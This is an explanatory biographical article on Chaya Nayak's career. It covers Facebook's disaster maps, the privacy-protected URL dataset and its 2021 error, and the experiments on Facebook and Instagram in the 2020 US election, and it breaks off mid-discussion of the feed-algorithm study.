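# Chaya Nayak: from research data sharing at Facebook to generative AI at Meta and OpenAI

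## Education, early career and Facebook's disaster maps

Chaya Nayak is a product manager and former data scientist who worked at Facebook (now Meta) from October 2016 to August 2025, then joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. For more than six years at Facebook, she worked on ways to let outsiders use the company's data, first aid agencies and then academics who wanted to study elections. In 2023 she moved to generative AI, software that produces text and images, and worked on Llama, Meta's family of large language models. She wrote her published work mostly with colleagues or on an employer's behalf, so her own part in a project is often hard to identify.

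The fullest account of Nayak's early years is an interview she gave to her old university, the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, just after she started at Facebook. The Interview Portal, a careers site, reposted it and mistakenly spelled out UWM as the University of Wisconsin, Madison. The repost links to an original on Milwaukee's website, and *Chaya Nayak* (2025), a profile by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, also places her bachelor's degree at Milwaukee. The profile mentions some study at Madison, but no degree from there.

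She graduated in 2011 in global studies, on the security track, with a certificate in peace studies and conflict resolution. She approached security through food, and in her third year she spent six months at the University of Hyderabad and six at the Watershed Organization Trust in Pune, where she studied whether aquaponics (raising fish and plants in one water system) could work in rural India. She told the university that the year had taught her about the obstacles nonprofits face in running programmes. On a summer fellowship, she took graduate courses in economics, statistics and policy at the University of California, Berkeley. After a year working in Milwaukee with the city's sustainability office and the Sweet Water Foundation, she returned to Berkeley on a full scholarship and finished a Master of Public Policy in 2014.

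Tandon's *'Perfect Next Chapter'* lists some jobs that the interview leaves out. Nayak was a project manager at Pathways to Empowerment in Pune in 2010, consulted for the Institute for the Future, and directed vendor teams in India and Africa for Samasource.

After Berkeley, Nayak consulted for Mexican consulates and then worked at two San Francisco start-ups, Quid and Premise. Premise collected economic data quickly and sold the analysis, and her clients there were mostly development institutions such as the World Bank. She studied whether a "sin tax" on cigarettes would have the economic effect its designers predicted. According to *Chaya Nayak*, a speaker biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she led this project in the Philippines with the government and the World Bank, tracking the tax's effects in near real time. Her first job at Facebook also involved providing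 private data quickly to slower public institutions.

### Her posts, and where the sources differ

When Nayak left Meta, several Indian outlets took the dates of her jobs from her LinkedIn profile. The middle column below uses those dates. The last column gives the titles that appear elsewhere, mostly on pages from when she held the jobs.

| Dates | Post, as press reports took it from LinkedIn | Title elsewhere |
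|---|---|---|
| Between 2014 and 2016 | Quid and Premise | Data Scientist (at Premise) |
| October 2016 to June 2018 | Head of Data for Good, Facebook | Research Manager / Data Scientist; Public Policy Research Manager (both undated) |
| June 2018 to May 2023 | Product Manager and Head of Open Research & Transparency, Facebook, later Meta | Strategic Initiatives Manager (April 2019); leader of the open research and transparency team (August 2020) |
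| May 2023 to August 2025 | Director of Product Management, Generative AI, Meta | Product Manager, Generative AI Data & Safety (October 2023); Director of Product Management, Llama (September 2024) |
| From August 2025 | Special Initiatives, OpenAI | Head of Certifications & Jobs Platform (January 2026) |

The sources agree on Nayak's employers and their order, but not on her job titles. StartupTalky's *Why Meta's Top AI Talent Is Walking Away* lists her as head of Open Research & Transparency from June 2018. But in April 2019, when Schrage and Nayak (2019) announced which academics would get Facebook data in *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media's Impact on Democracy*, she signed as Strategic Initiatives Manager. By the end of August 2020, Wagner (2020), in *Facebook enlists researchers to study its impact on 2020 election*, described her as the leader of the team,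 known as FORT.

Her titles for 2023 conflict in the same way. The profile lists her as a director from May, but the speaker list for Meta's *Developer State of the Union* (2023), held that October, lists her as a product manager for generative AI data and safety. "Director" appears in the listing for Meta's *Llama 101* (2024), a talk she gave in September 2024. The most likely explanation is that people often list several years of work under the last title they held. If so, she held the titles "head" and "director" by the end of each period but may not have held them at the start.

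Nayak's first job at Facebook was on the public policy side, but both of her generative AI titles at Meta were in product management, the job of deciding what a product should do and getting it built. The most recent title in the table comes from *Testimony of Chaya Nayak* (Nayak, 2026), her statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

### Data for Good and the disaster maps

Data for Good is Facebook's programme for sharing aggregated data with humanitarian groups and researchers. In a farewell post quoted in Storyboard18's *'Perfect next chapter'* (2025), Nayak wrote that she had joined "to help jumpstart Data for Good". In the alumni interview, she said she was leading an effort to get crisis-response organisations the data they needed after natural disasters.

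Disaster Maps came out of that effort in June 2017. Jackman, a colleague of Nayak's with the title of Public Policy Research Manager, announced it publicly in *Using Data to Help Communities Recover and Rebuild*, which named UNICEF, the Red Cross federation and the World Food Programme as the first partners. Nayak co-wrote the two documents that explain the method. She is second of thirteen authors on the launch-day post, *Facebook Disaster Maps* (Maas, Nayak and colleagues, 2017), and sixth of seven on a conference paper, *Facebook Disaster Maps* (Maas, Iyer and colleagues, 2019). The paper came out almost a year after she moved to her next team, according to the dates on LinkedIn.

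The maps contain only aggregated data, meaning counts or averages over groups of people, with no records of individuals. An aid agency can learn how many Facebook users were in a given part of a town on a given afternoon, but not who they were. Facebook keeps the raw location data.

Facebook uses data from people who have switched on location services, whose phones send it their latitude and longitude at regular intervals. For each time window, typically eight hours, Facebook assigns each person to the place where they appeared most often, choosing the later place if there is a tie. It then counts the people in each tile of a grid. In 2017 each tile was a square 600 metres on a side. The 2019 paper describes a choice of grids, the coarsest with tiles about 4.9 kilometres on a side at the equator. Each finer level divides a tile into four, so tiles three levels down are roughly 600 metres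 on a side. Facebook could also count people by administrative area, which helps agencies combine the figures with census data.

At launch there were three kinds of map. One showed where users were, and another showed how many had moved between each pair of tiles. The third showed the share of people who had marked themselves safe after being invited to do so by Safety Check, a Facebook feature for people near a disaster. That share is hard to interpret because, as Maas and colleagues warned in 2017, someone who hasn't checked in may be in danger, have no signal, or be so far from the disaster that they saw no reason to answer.

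The 2019 paper keeps the population and movement maps, has no Safety Check map, and adds three others:

- **Power availability** counts how often Android phones connect to a charger. A sharp fall across a whole district suggests that the grid is down, though some people charge from cars or generators.
- **Network coverage** uses the identifiers of the mobile antennas that phones connect to, and estimates how many antennas are still serving each tile.
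- **Displacement** follows people for weeks or months. Facebook works out a home city for each person from their internet connections one to five weeks before the disaster, and keeps only those who were still there in the final week. It then finds each person's most common city in every week afterwards.

The Tubbs Fire struck Sonoma County, California, in October 2017. The displacement map for the day after it started shows a dot for each city with at least 100 arrivals, and the only dot outside the affected area is on San Francisco. Two weeks later there were dots around the Bay Area and one on Los Angeles, and by January there were more. But some people from Sonoma would have been in Los Angeles by January even without the fire, and the map has no baseline to subtract them.

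### The baseline, and one tile worked through

The other four kinds in the 2019 paper do have a baseline, which is needed to tell whether a count of 120 people in a tile is higher or lower than usual. In 2017 Facebook used the average for the same time of day over the previous three weeks. By 2019 it was using between five and thirteen weeks and also matching the day of the week, so that a Saturday night was compared with other Saturday nights.

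Here is one tile with invented numbers. On the five Saturdays before a flood, between noon and eight in the evening, Facebook counted 185, 195, 200, 205 and 215 users there. The mean is 200 and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count normally varies, is 10 (dividing by five). Before going further Facebook pulls in freak values, such as a festival weekend, to the limits that would contain 95 per cent of a bell curve with that mean and spread. Those limits are about 180 and 220 here, so nothing changes. On the Saturday of the flood the count is 120. Facebook computes two things:

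- Percentage change = (120 − 200) / (200 + 1), or about −40 per cent. The 1 is there to prevent division by zero in empty tiles.
- Z-score = (120 − 200) / 10 = −8. The loss is eight times the tile's normal variation. (If a tile has no variation at all, Facebook divides by about 0.1.)

The z-score is a better measure of how unusual a change is. In a tile beside a stadium, where the count varies by 80 from week to week, the same loss would be an identical percentage change but have a z-score of only −1.

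Facebook then blurs the figures to protect people in thinly populated places. It adds a little random noise to the counts and averages each tile with its neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight. The averaging removes random variation, but it also blurs the boundary of a real evacuation. Suppose the tiles around ours also have a baseline of 200 but still hold 160 people on average, and that together they get half the weight. The published count for our tile becomes 140, and a fall of 40 per cent appears as one of 30 per cent.

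Finally, Facebook removes both the baseline and the crisis count if either is below a threshold. If the threshold were 10, again an invented figure, a rural tile that usually has 14 users and now has 3 would disappear from the data. Most of its users have gone, but a hurried reader could take the gap in the map for a place where nothing happened. I don't see a way to avoid this and keep the privacy protection, because the rule exists to hide groups as small as three people.

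### What the maps were good for

The best-documented early use of Disaster Maps was during the Thomas Fire, which burned in Ventura and Santa Barbara counties in December 2017. Direct Relief, a medical aid charity based in Santa Barbara, was handing out N-95 masks against the smoke and had to decide where to send them as the fire and wind shifted. Its staff had learned about Disaster Maps at a webinar a few weeks before. The maps showed them which neighbourhoods had emptied and let them overlay the smoke plume on the areas where people remained. When mudslides hit Montecito in January, they used the same data to compare people's movements with the official evacuation zones.

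Facebook charged nothing, but Direct Relief had to sign a data-sharing agreement and accept tight limits on access. By May 2019 more than 30 large nonprofits and UN agencies were partners. In Puerto Rico, after Hurricane Maria, NetHope and the American Red Cross used the disaster maps to help place nearly 100 Wi-Fi hotspots. After the 2018 floods in Kerala, the charity SEEDS India watched for people starting to return home and timed a collection drive to coincide with their return.

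These stories come from satisfied users, none of whom checked what would have happened without the maps. Maas and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the reports were anecdotal and said that a rigorous evaluation was difficult but should be attempted.

They also acknowledged weaknesses in the data and advised using the maps alongside other sources. The maps cover only Facebook users, and most cover only those with location services on, who may differ a good deal from their neighbours. This problem is worst where few people are online. The maps also could not show why users were missing. When Cyclone Gaja hit southern India in November 2018, the number of users fell steeply around the coastal city of Nagapattinam, and so did the number of working antennas. People might have fled, lost power or lost their signal, and the maps could not distinguish between these.

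Aid groups were still using the data in 2026. CrisisReady's *Sandy Fire, Southern California, United States* (2026) used Meta's Data for Good to follow a fire that started in Simi Valley on 18 May, now with a baseline from 90 days before the fire. In Bell Canyon, which was under a mandatory evacuation order, the number of active users fell by an average of 9 per cent. CrisisReady connected the drop to the closure of the canyon's access road, but the evidence is weak because the baseline was only 254 users, about 15 per cent of the adults, and the drop was roughly 23 people.

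The figures are more reliable for larger places. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, CrisisReady measured a 70 per cent fall in Altadena and reported that Facebook user counts tracked census population closely across the region, with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). This suggests good coverage, but it is weaker evidence that Facebook users behave like everyone else, because a town with more residents will have more Facebook users whether or not they flee at the same rate as their neighbours.

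Gaps in the map have also appeared in practice. During Hurricane Milton in October 2024, CrisisReady had no usable figure for some places on the Florida coast, including Anna Maria, and treated them as fully or nearly fully evacuated, which was sensible with a hurricane coming ashore. In Jamaica, after Hurricane Melissa in late 2025, it cautioned that some apparent returns might only be phones reconnecting as the power came back, the reverse of the Nagapattinam problem.

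## Sharing Facebook's link data with academics

Nayak's second job at Facebook was getting data to academics who study elections. Aid agencies could work with an approximate count of people in a map tile, but the academics wanted to know how many people had seen a false news story, which way those people leaned politically and whether they shared it. They also wanted to publish their findings whether or not Facebook liked them.

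In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz built by an academic. Gary King, a Harvard political scientist, had met Facebook executives that month to ask for more data for researchers, but left without a commitment. According to Financial Advisor, Facebook called him soon after the scandal broke. The scandal gave the company a reason to let outsiders study its effect on elections, but it also showed the risk of letting researchers take user data away with them.

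King and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, then founded Social Science One, an academic body to arrange researchers' access to the data. Academics would choose the projects by peer review, eight charitable foundations would pay for the research, and Facebook would supply the data and have no veto over the findings. But Facebook would help choose the commission of scholars that oversaw the scheme, and it kept the right to check papers for confidential or personal information before publication.

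### Two months' work in twenty

In April 2019, Schrage and Nayak announced the first grants. The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit that ran the peer review, had chosen more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries. The researchers immediately got two tools that Facebook already had: CrowdTangle, which tracked the popularity of public posts, and an interface to its library of political ads. They had to wait for the URLs data set, the collection of publicly shared web links that most of them had applied to use.

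In June, Facebook trained more than 50 of the academics on a system that let them analyse data remotely without taking a copy. DeGregorio, Hillenbrand and colleagues (2019) described the system and a first batch of links in *Preserving privacy while fostering meaningful research on elections and democracy*. Each link came with its title, a summary, any rating from fact-checkers and the country where people had shared it most. Nayak is listed last of the five authors because the order is alphabetical.

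Social Science One announced a larger release in September 2019, with about 32 million links and noisy counts of how often people had shared them publicly or reported them as false news, spam or hate speech. It had no figures for views, so researchers could not tell how many people had seen a false story.

Those figures arrived in early 2020, when Nayak (2020) announced a dataset of more than 38 million links in *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research on social media's impact*. It counted views, clicks, shares and reactions, and researchers could split the counts by age, gender, country and month. For Americans, they could also split them by political leaning, which Facebook estimated from the pages people followed. By her account, Facebook had spent more than $11 million over two years and assigned more than 20 full-time staff to the work, making it the project's largest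 contributor.

Nayak presented the release as fulfilling a promise made in July 2018. King and Persily wrote in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they had expected the work to take about two months, but it had taken twenty. They spent most of that time negotiating with Facebook over what they called its "increasingly conservative views of privacy and the law", getting its departments to agree, and waiting for it to build secure systems.

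On 11 December 2019, two months before the full release, the co-chairs and European advisory committee of Social Science One complained in a public statement that platforms had made independent research on disinformation and polarisation "virtually impossible" by restricting scholars' access.

Facebook sometimes argued that the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and the company's privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but pointed out that they would not have to pay if they were wrong. Facebook had just paid a five-billion-dollar fine over Cambridge Analytica.

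### What differential privacy promises

Facebook and the academics settled on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that results barely depend on any one person's data. The original plan was k-anonymity, which requires every published record to match at least k people, but privacy researchers objected that this gave no substantive protection. King and Persily had thought that publishing totals per link, vetting the researchers and auditing their work would be enough. They accepted the stricter method as "a technological solution to a political problem".

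Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, set out the guarantee. Facebook paid four of the five authors as privacy advisers, and the fifth was a Facebook employee for part of the drafting, though the advisers kept full editorial control. The definition is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the procedure that turns raw data into published figures. D is the raw data, D′ is the same data without one person's records (the rule must also hold with the two swapped), and S is any set of possible results. The number ε limits how much more likely a result can become because that person is included, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails. If both were zero, the published figures would be equally likely whatever the data contained, so any release that provides information has to give up some privacy.

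Suppose someone tries to work out from the published figures whether a particular person is in the data, using a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the people who aren't. With ε at 0.5 and δ at zero, the test can correctly identify at most about 8 per cent of the people who are. With ε at 3, the same calculation gives a maximum above 100 per cent, so it places no limit on how many the test can identify.

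Facebook modified the definition to protect each action rather than each person, so D′ lacks one action, such as one user viewing one link, but keeps everything else the user did. Someone who shared a hundred articles from one website could plausibly deny having shared any particular one, but might not be able to deny sharing a lot of links.

The protection also weakens as a person's actions add up. In an example from Kifer and colleagues, each action has an ε of 0.001, so someone with 1,000 actions gets something close to person-level protection with an ε of 1, and someone with 3,000 gets an ε of 3. Facebook therefore set the noise so that the combined actions of a user busier than 99 per cent of the others had strong protection. The busiest 1 per cent got weaker protection. Kifer and colleagues called this a principled compromise and urged organisations that use it to keep working towards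 person-level protection.

Nayak's February post didn't mention the compromise. She wrote that results would be the same whether or not a given individual was in the data, and that people could plausibly deny that their information was there. That describes person-level privacy, though even person-level privacy only keeps the results nearly the same. Most users had close to that level of protection, but a heavy user reading the post would have thought they were better protected than they were.

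She is also listed as an author of the technical documentation, *Facebook Privacy-Protected Full URLs Data Set* (Messing, DeGregorio and colleagues, 2020). She is sixth of seven in a list that is alphabetical after the first name. A later paper by Facebook staff and academics cites the same documentation with a different list of seven authors that omits her. It is hard to tell from either list what she contributed.

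### Reading a count through the noise

The later paper, *Exact Privacy Analysis of the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022), uses the noise level for views given in the documentation. The very active user had viewed 51,914 links, with a link counted again for each further month in which they saw it. To cover them all, Facebook added random noise with a standard deviation of 2,228 to every view count, which gives that user an ε of 0.349 and a δ of one in 100,000. The noise follows a bell curve centred on zero, so about 95 per cent of published counts are within 4,400 of the true number.

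Each count covers one link, one month and one narrow group, such as conservative American women aged 25 to 34. If 300 women in that group saw a link, noise will usually put the published figure somewhere between −4,100 and 4,700, so nobody can tell it from zero. (Facebook left the negative numbers in because rounding them up to zero would push averages too high.) If 500,000 saw it, the published figure will usually be within 1 per cent of the truth. Click counts have their own noise, so they are also unreliable for links that few people click.

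Adding the groups together still leaves too much noise to measure links with few views. The table splits each month's American data into 126 groups, by seven categories of age, three of gender and six of political leaning. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of counts added, so the noise in one month's total has a standard deviation of about 25,000. That is larger than the whole count for a link with 10,000 American views that month, but a link with five million can still be measured to within about 1 per cent.

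Empty months add to the noise, because Facebook had to include a noisy row for every month even if nobody saw the link. Over the 31 months of the 2020 release, the noise in one link's American total reaches about 139,000. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* advises researchers to keep only the period soon after a link is first posted, when most of the activity happens. Keeping only two months cuts the noise to about 35,000.

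Noise can also distort the relationship between two quantities. Suppose a researcher uses view counts to predict something else, and the true counts vary across links as much as the noise does. A standard regression will find, on average, half the real effect, because half the variation in the published counts is noise. In more complicated analyses, the estimated effect can be too large or have the wrong sign. In *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, Evans and King provided software that uses the known noise level to correct for this, and Facebook adapted it for its own research system. The corrected estimates are less certain than estimates from the raw data, but they aren't systematically wrong.

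Many researchers stayed with popular material. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) studied only news sites among the 2,629 most-viewed domains, the top 1 per cent, because noise would swamp the data for smaller ones. The same problem would make small extremist websites much harder to study. The top domains account for over 77 per cent of American link views, so they are a reasonable choice for studying what most people saw. The researchers found two periods between 2017 and 2020 when the gap between liberals' and conservatives' news widened and the quality of news fell.

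### The 100-share rule and the missing half

Facebook included a link only if about 100 people had shared it publicly, to keep out things like private photo albums. This cruder safeguard distorted some results more than the noise did, although the noise got most of the attention. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, compared the data with the research company Nielsen's records of every page its panel members visited on desktop computers. In December 2018 fake news sites received 2.5 per cent of the panel's clicks from Facebook, but 10 per cent of the clicks in Facebook's data.

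To find out why, Allen and colleagues took 1,000 random links from the panel and looked for them in the Facebook data. They found 84 per cent of the fake news links, 50 per cent of the other news links and 23 per cent of the rest. People click on shop adverts and fundraising pages without sharing them publicly, so the rule removed much of the ordinary traffic and made fake news look about four times as common as it was.

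Within weeks of that paper, Fabio Giglietto, a media researcher at the University of Urbino, found a different fault in the links data. He compared the data with a report Facebook had published in August 2021 on the most widely viewed content in the United States, and the two didn't match. Facebook had left American users with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its users in the country, out of the links data. Figures for other countries were unaffected.

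Facebook told researchers on 10 September that its data was incomplete, apologising for "the inconvenience" by email and again on a call. A spokesperson, Mavis Jones, blamed a "technical error", according to Engadget's *Facebook has been giving misinformation researchers incomplete data*. Megan Squire, one of 47 people on the call, said that every project represented there was at risk and some were "completely destroyed". *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reported that doctorates were also in danger.

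Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* quotes a Washington Post report in which King said that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and that dozens of papers relied on it. Persily, who had already stepped down as co-chair, called the error "a friggin' outrage" and an argument for government regulation.

The error had lasted about nineteen months. Facebook had hired a security firm to attack the research system and had consulted professors about privacy, but those checks could not show whether half the users were missing. Nayak led the research team when the error was discovered. Neither Facebook's explanation nor the reports by Engadget and Smith attribute the error to any individual.

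Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis once Facebook had corrected the data. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note*, give these shares of clicks from Facebook in December 2018:

| Type of site | Nielsen panel | Facebook data, original | Facebook data, corrected | Panel links also in Facebook's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 2.5% | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Other news | 24% | 38% | 36% | 39% |
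| Everything else | 74% | 52% | 57% | 55% |

Their main finding held, though the overstatement fell from about four times to about three. The missing users had clicked on fake news less than the others, so the mistake had made Facebook look worse than it was. The corrected figure for fake news also matches the last column, which is further evidence that the 100-share rule caused the gap, rather than another difference, such as desktop versus mobile use.

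Not all the other papers were as lucky, and King warned that the damage could range from slight to serious. Comparisons of liberals with conservatives should have been largely unaffected, since the missing people belonged to neither group. But totals for the whole United States left out about half the population, who were less political than the rest.

### FORT's tools and the disputes of 2021

Nayak's team, Facebook Open Research and Transparency (FORT), also worked on the 2020 election study and on tools for other kinds of data. In early 2021 it opened a dataset showing how advertisers had targeted more than 1.3 million political and social-issue ads in the three months before the 2020 US election. Later that year it began giving selected academics a Researcher API, an interface for searching public Facebook posts. Both had to be used inside a system that Facebook controlled.

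A group at Princeton University wanted the ad-targeting data but would not sign Facebook's contract, which let the company review papers before publication and have confidential information removed. The group planned to study how Facebook's advertising system works and feared that, once the research was finished, its findings might count as confidential. Facebook would not negotiate the terms. Nayak had described the equivalent check on the links project as a limited review against accidental leaks, but how limited such a review is depends on who defines "confidential".

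New York University's Ad Observatory avoided the contract by collecting its own data. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political ads they saw. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its official tools. It called the project unauthorised scraping (automated copying of its pages). According to Ingram, Facebook objected that the extension took information without users' consent. The volunteers had agreed, so the objection could only concern other people whose information the extension might pick up. Laura Edelson, who led the project, told Engadget that Facebook was silencing her team because their work "often calls attention to problems on its platform".

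Facebook cited its settlement with the FTC in its defence, as it had in the negotiations over the links. Input reported that the FTC then wrote to the company that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The letter supports King and Persily's reading of the American rules, but it doesn't establish whether this particular extension was safe, and it doesn't apply to the GDPR, the other half of Facebook's case.

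### Researchers' access in 2026

In February 2020 King and Persily asked regulators in Brussels and Washington to protect companies that share data for research, and to make sharing compulsory. The European Union has since made some sharing compulsory through its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, to give qualified researchers access to public data. Since 29 October 2025 researchers have also been able to apply for data that the platforms don't publish. Their project must concern a serious risk in the EU, such as harm to elections, and a national regulator vets the applicants (for Meta, normally Ireland's). Meta can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but it no longer chooses which researchers get access.

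In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had made it too burdensome for researchers to obtain even public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. If the Commission confirms this in a final decision, it could fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

American researchers studying American voters can't rely on the European law and have to use what Meta offers. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, covers public posts on Facebook and Instagram and includes view counts, but only approved researchers from universities and nonprofits can use it. The general public gets much less, such as Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), which covers the first quarter of the year and is the latest in the series where Giglietto found his clue.

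Giglietto continued to use the links data. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) compared views with shares for 130,448 widely shared links from 2017 to 2022. Links with strongly partisan audiences got fewer views per share, and that penalty doubled while Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election were in force. They concluded that Facebook's intervention had reduced the reach of partisan links, because friendship networks would not have changed so quickly.

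## The study of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election

On 31 August 2020, nine weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook announced a study of how Facebook and Instagram affect voters. Nayak, then head of FORT, and Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who ran Facebook's global affairs, wrote the announcement, according to Silicon Republic's *Independent researchers to investigate Facebook's role in elections* (2020).

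The links data could show how many people had seen a false story, but not whether seeing it had changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers had to change what some users saw and compare them with users whose feeds stayed the same. Only Facebook could do this, so 17 academics designed the experiments with Facebook's researchers. King and Persily explained in *New Data, New Datasets, New Research Projects* that only Facebook employees would handle the private data, while the academics would work with versions that protected users' privacy. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who both chaired committees at Social Science One, led the academics and chose the other 15.

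### Consent, payment and the other safeguards

Facebook promised not to pay the academics. As in the links project, it could review their papers before publication but not block them. Facebook and the academics would register their hypotheses and methods in advance, so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, would observe the project and publish his assessment.

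Nayak told reporters that users had to consent to take part and would be paid, according to the Bloomberg journalist Kurt Wagner. This was true of the experiments, but the researchers also analysed aggregated data on American users in general, as Facebook had announced they would, without asking each person's permission.

Tucker told Bloomberg that taking no money from Facebook was "crucial to our independence". The academics took none for this study, but nine of them, including Tucker and Stroud, later disclosed other past or present financial ties to the company. The disclosure form covered grants, consulting, fees and shares.

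Facebook expected between 200,000 and 400,000 participants, and the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest. The first four came out in July 2023.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

One theory is that Facebook divides Americans by surrounding them with people who agree with them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested this theory on 23,377 users. Facebook's existing software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). The researchers scored pages and groups by their audiences, and counted any source at 0.4 or below as liberal and any at 0.6 or above as conservative. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook showed a random half of the participants posts from their own side lower in the feed, including posts unrelated to politics.

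People in the treated half saw about 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, or 36 per cent of everything they saw, compared with 143 posts, or 54 per cent, for the others. More of the content that replaced these posts came from sources in the political middle than from sources on the other side. The treated group also saw slightly less uncivil content and less from accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation, but they were more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

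In surveys after the election, Nyhan and colleagues detected no change in any of their eight main measures of political attitudes. One was affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

### Paying people to log off

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram. Their main analysis covered 19,857 of the 10.6 million Facebook users they invited, and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27 per cent $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and everyone else $25 to stay off for the first of those weeks. The comparison therefore covers the other five weeks. On a typical day, 15 to 20 per cent of the $150 group logged in anyway, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for this.

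People who left Facebook took part in politics less, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer online petitions. They knew less about recent news but were also less likely to believe some false stories, including one about millions of fraudulent ballots. Their overall improvement at telling true claims from false ones wasn't statistically significant. Turnout didn't measurably change. The estimated effect on votes was a small shift away from Donald Trump, which just missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

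The null result for affective polarisation was close to statistically significant. Polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations among people who left Facebook, with a plausible range from zero to 0.062. Taken alone, that would just pass the usual test of significance. But Allcott and colleagues were testing many outcomes, some of which would pass by chance, and this result was not significant after they corrected for that.

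Allcott and colleagues also cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, the central estimate would undo about eighteen months of growth, and the top of the range about three years. They call the effect small relative to the long-term trend, which is fair given four decades of growth. But if the effect is real, it would be large for five weeks without one app.

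### What a few weeks can show

These experiments are good evidence against large, quick effects on the people who took part. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out a change of more than 0.12 standard deviations in any of their eight measures, so a platform probably can't calm its users before an election by showing them fewer posts from their own side.

The results are much weaker evidence on whether Facebook helped to polarise the country in the first place. Many participants had used it for years, and three months of a different feed may not reverse the effects of that use, though Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their results varied with how long people had been on Facebook. For ethical reasons they only reduced like-minded posts, and they warned that the harm from adding more might exceed the benefit from removing some. The timing may also have hidden an effect. In an earlier experiment,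 before the 2018 midterms, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that Facebook matters less in a presidential election because people hear so much about politics elsewhere.

A longer experiment of the same type would still miss effects on society as a whole. If Facebook polarises Americans by rewarding angry politicians and changing what newspapers cover, someone who logs off still hears those politicians and reads those newspapers, so the experiment compares two groups that Facebook has affected in the same way. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials suit outcomes that each person experiences separately, whereas polarisation depends on how people influence one another. The argument shows that these experiments could not have detected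 such an effect, not that Facebook has one.

### Meta's reading and the observer's verdict

When the first papers appeared, Clegg wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". Nyhan and colleagues partly agreed, writing that their findings "challenge popular narratives blaming social media echo chambers" for the problems of American democracy. But they concluded more narrowly that reducing like-minded content did not seem to offer a simple solution.

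Michael Wagner thought Clegg had gone beyond the evidence, as did the journal *Science*, which published three of the four papers. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner said he knew of nobody serious who blamed polarisation on social media alone. The word "alone" makes Clegg's claim easy to defend but not very informative.

Clegg also wrote that the academics had enjoyed "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner disagreed. He had watched more than 500 hours of meetings, held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academics' team, and talked to outside experts and research funders. In *Science* he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but described the arrangement as "independence by permission from Meta" and said it should not be a model for future work.

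The reasons Wagner gave Hendrix were mostly about what Meta controlled before anyone wrote a paper. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, but Meta paid for the study, kept the raw data, and would not let the academics invent new versions of the feed to test. Meta also refused one team data on who was connected to whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all, since another team had some. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta's staff had held back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

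Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and had told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. They were also the quickest to analyse, so there was an innocent reason for the order, but the early headlines were still good for Meta.

The argument about control was still going in November 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, rejected a charge that they had let industry partners control how the study coded its variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that failing to disclose that reliance obstructs peer review. The first criticism applies to the like-minded experiment, which depended on Facebook's estimates of people's politics,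 but the second doesn't, because Nyhan and colleagues disclosed the classifier and compared its scores with what people said about their own politics.

### The emergency changes to the feed

The most specific challenge concerned another of the 2023 papers, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues' *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. For the same three months, the researchers replaced some users' algorithmic Facebook feed with one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on Facebook and saw more untrustworthy content, but their polarisation did not significantly change. Readers could conclude that Facebook's algorithm protected people from misinformation.

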